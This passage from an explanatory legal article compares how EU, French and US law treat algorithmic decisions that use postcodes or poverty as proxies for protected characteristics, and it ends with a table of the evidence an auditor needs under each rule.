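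European law does not treat every use of a revealing feature as discrimination. In *Jyske Finans*, a 2017 case, a Danish lender had asked a Danish citizen for additional identification because he was born in Bosnia and Herzegovina. The Court of Justice found neither direct nor indirect discrimination by ethnic origin, reasoning that a person's country of birth is not enough to determine their ethnic origin. Yet country of birth may well reveal more about ethnic origin than many postcodes do. The facts in Dupnitsa, where the company had linked the problem to Roma people, explain the difference between the cases better than any measure of how well a feature predicts ethnic origin.

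### When the address or poverty is itself protected

In some places, a claimant does not have to connect a postcode with ethnic origin. France made place of residence a protected characteristic in 2014. Someone who refuses to hire a person or provide a service because of their address can face up to three years in prison and a fine of €45,000. French civil law also prohibits this discrimination, though a company may be able to justify different treatment in access to goods and services if it has a legitimate aim and uses necessary and appropriate means. A flood insurer would have to rely on such an exception to treat customers differently by address.

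French employment law expressly allows measures that favour residents of certain areas if they aim to promote equal treatment. An employer can therefore recruit in a deprived neighbourhood without breaking the ban on discrimination by place of residence, while the US credit rule could treat a lender's similar policy as an intentional proxy.

In 2016, France also banned discrimination based on particular vulnerability due to a person's economic situation, if that situation is apparent or known to whoever discriminates. This protects poor people more directly than most European laws do, but it is unclear how the ban applies when a model infers poverty from other data and no employee knows about it.

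EU equality directives do not cover socioeconomic status. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights lists "social origin" and "property", but it mainly binds EU institutions, and national governments when they apply EU law. In most of Europe, someone a company rejects because of a postcode in a poor area must therefore rely on national law or show a link to another protected characteristic, such as ethnic origin. The US credit statute protects people whose income comes from public assistance, but not poor people in general.

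### What evidence does each rule require?

| Rule | What an auditor should look for |
|---|---|
| US credit rule of 2026 | The lender's reasons for choosing or keeping the postcode |
| Fair Housing Act, and state laws that cover effects | A gap that the policy causes, the business need for the policy, and alternatives with a smaller gap |
| Illinois employment law | What the employer uses ZIP codes for, and differences in results between groups |
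| EU law on direct discrimination | A criterion inextricably linked to a protected characteristic, or signs that the characteristic was a reason for the decision |
| EU law on indirect discrimination | A particular disadvantage for the group, and evidence for each step of the justification |
| French law on residence | A different decision for the same person at a different address |

A gap in approval rates is most useful as evidence under laws that cover effects, but it is not enough by itself. In *Inclusive Communities*, the Supreme Court required claimants to identify a policy that causes the gap. An auditor in the invented city could do this by changing applicants' districts and showing that the entire 20-point gap disappears when the lender treats both districts alike. The auditor would then look for a model that predicts defaults equally well with a smaller gap.

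Under the US credit rule, the same gap is at most a clue that the lender intended to discriminate. The auditor would also need design documents, internal messages and records of the models the lender rejected. Evidence that the lender knew about the gap and refused an equally accurate alternative might support a claim of intent, although the CFPB left the courts to decide what counts as proof. Some lenders had asked the agency to confirm that they could still estimate applicants' race to check their own compliance. It declined, saying that the necessary guidance would be too detailed for a regulation. A lender worried only about this rule may prefer not to measure its gaps, since the results could later be used as evidence that it knew about them.

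Claims like the one in *CHEZ* can succeed without data on any individual's ethnicity. The company treated everyone in the district alike, so the district's ethnic make-up was enough to show who bore the disadvantage. If a model also used income or debts, neighbours would receive different decisions, and an auditor could not rely on that make-up. In France, an auditor does not need group data to prove discrimination by residence. An address swap directly tests whether the model treats people differently because of where they live, though it reveals only part of a racial disparity.
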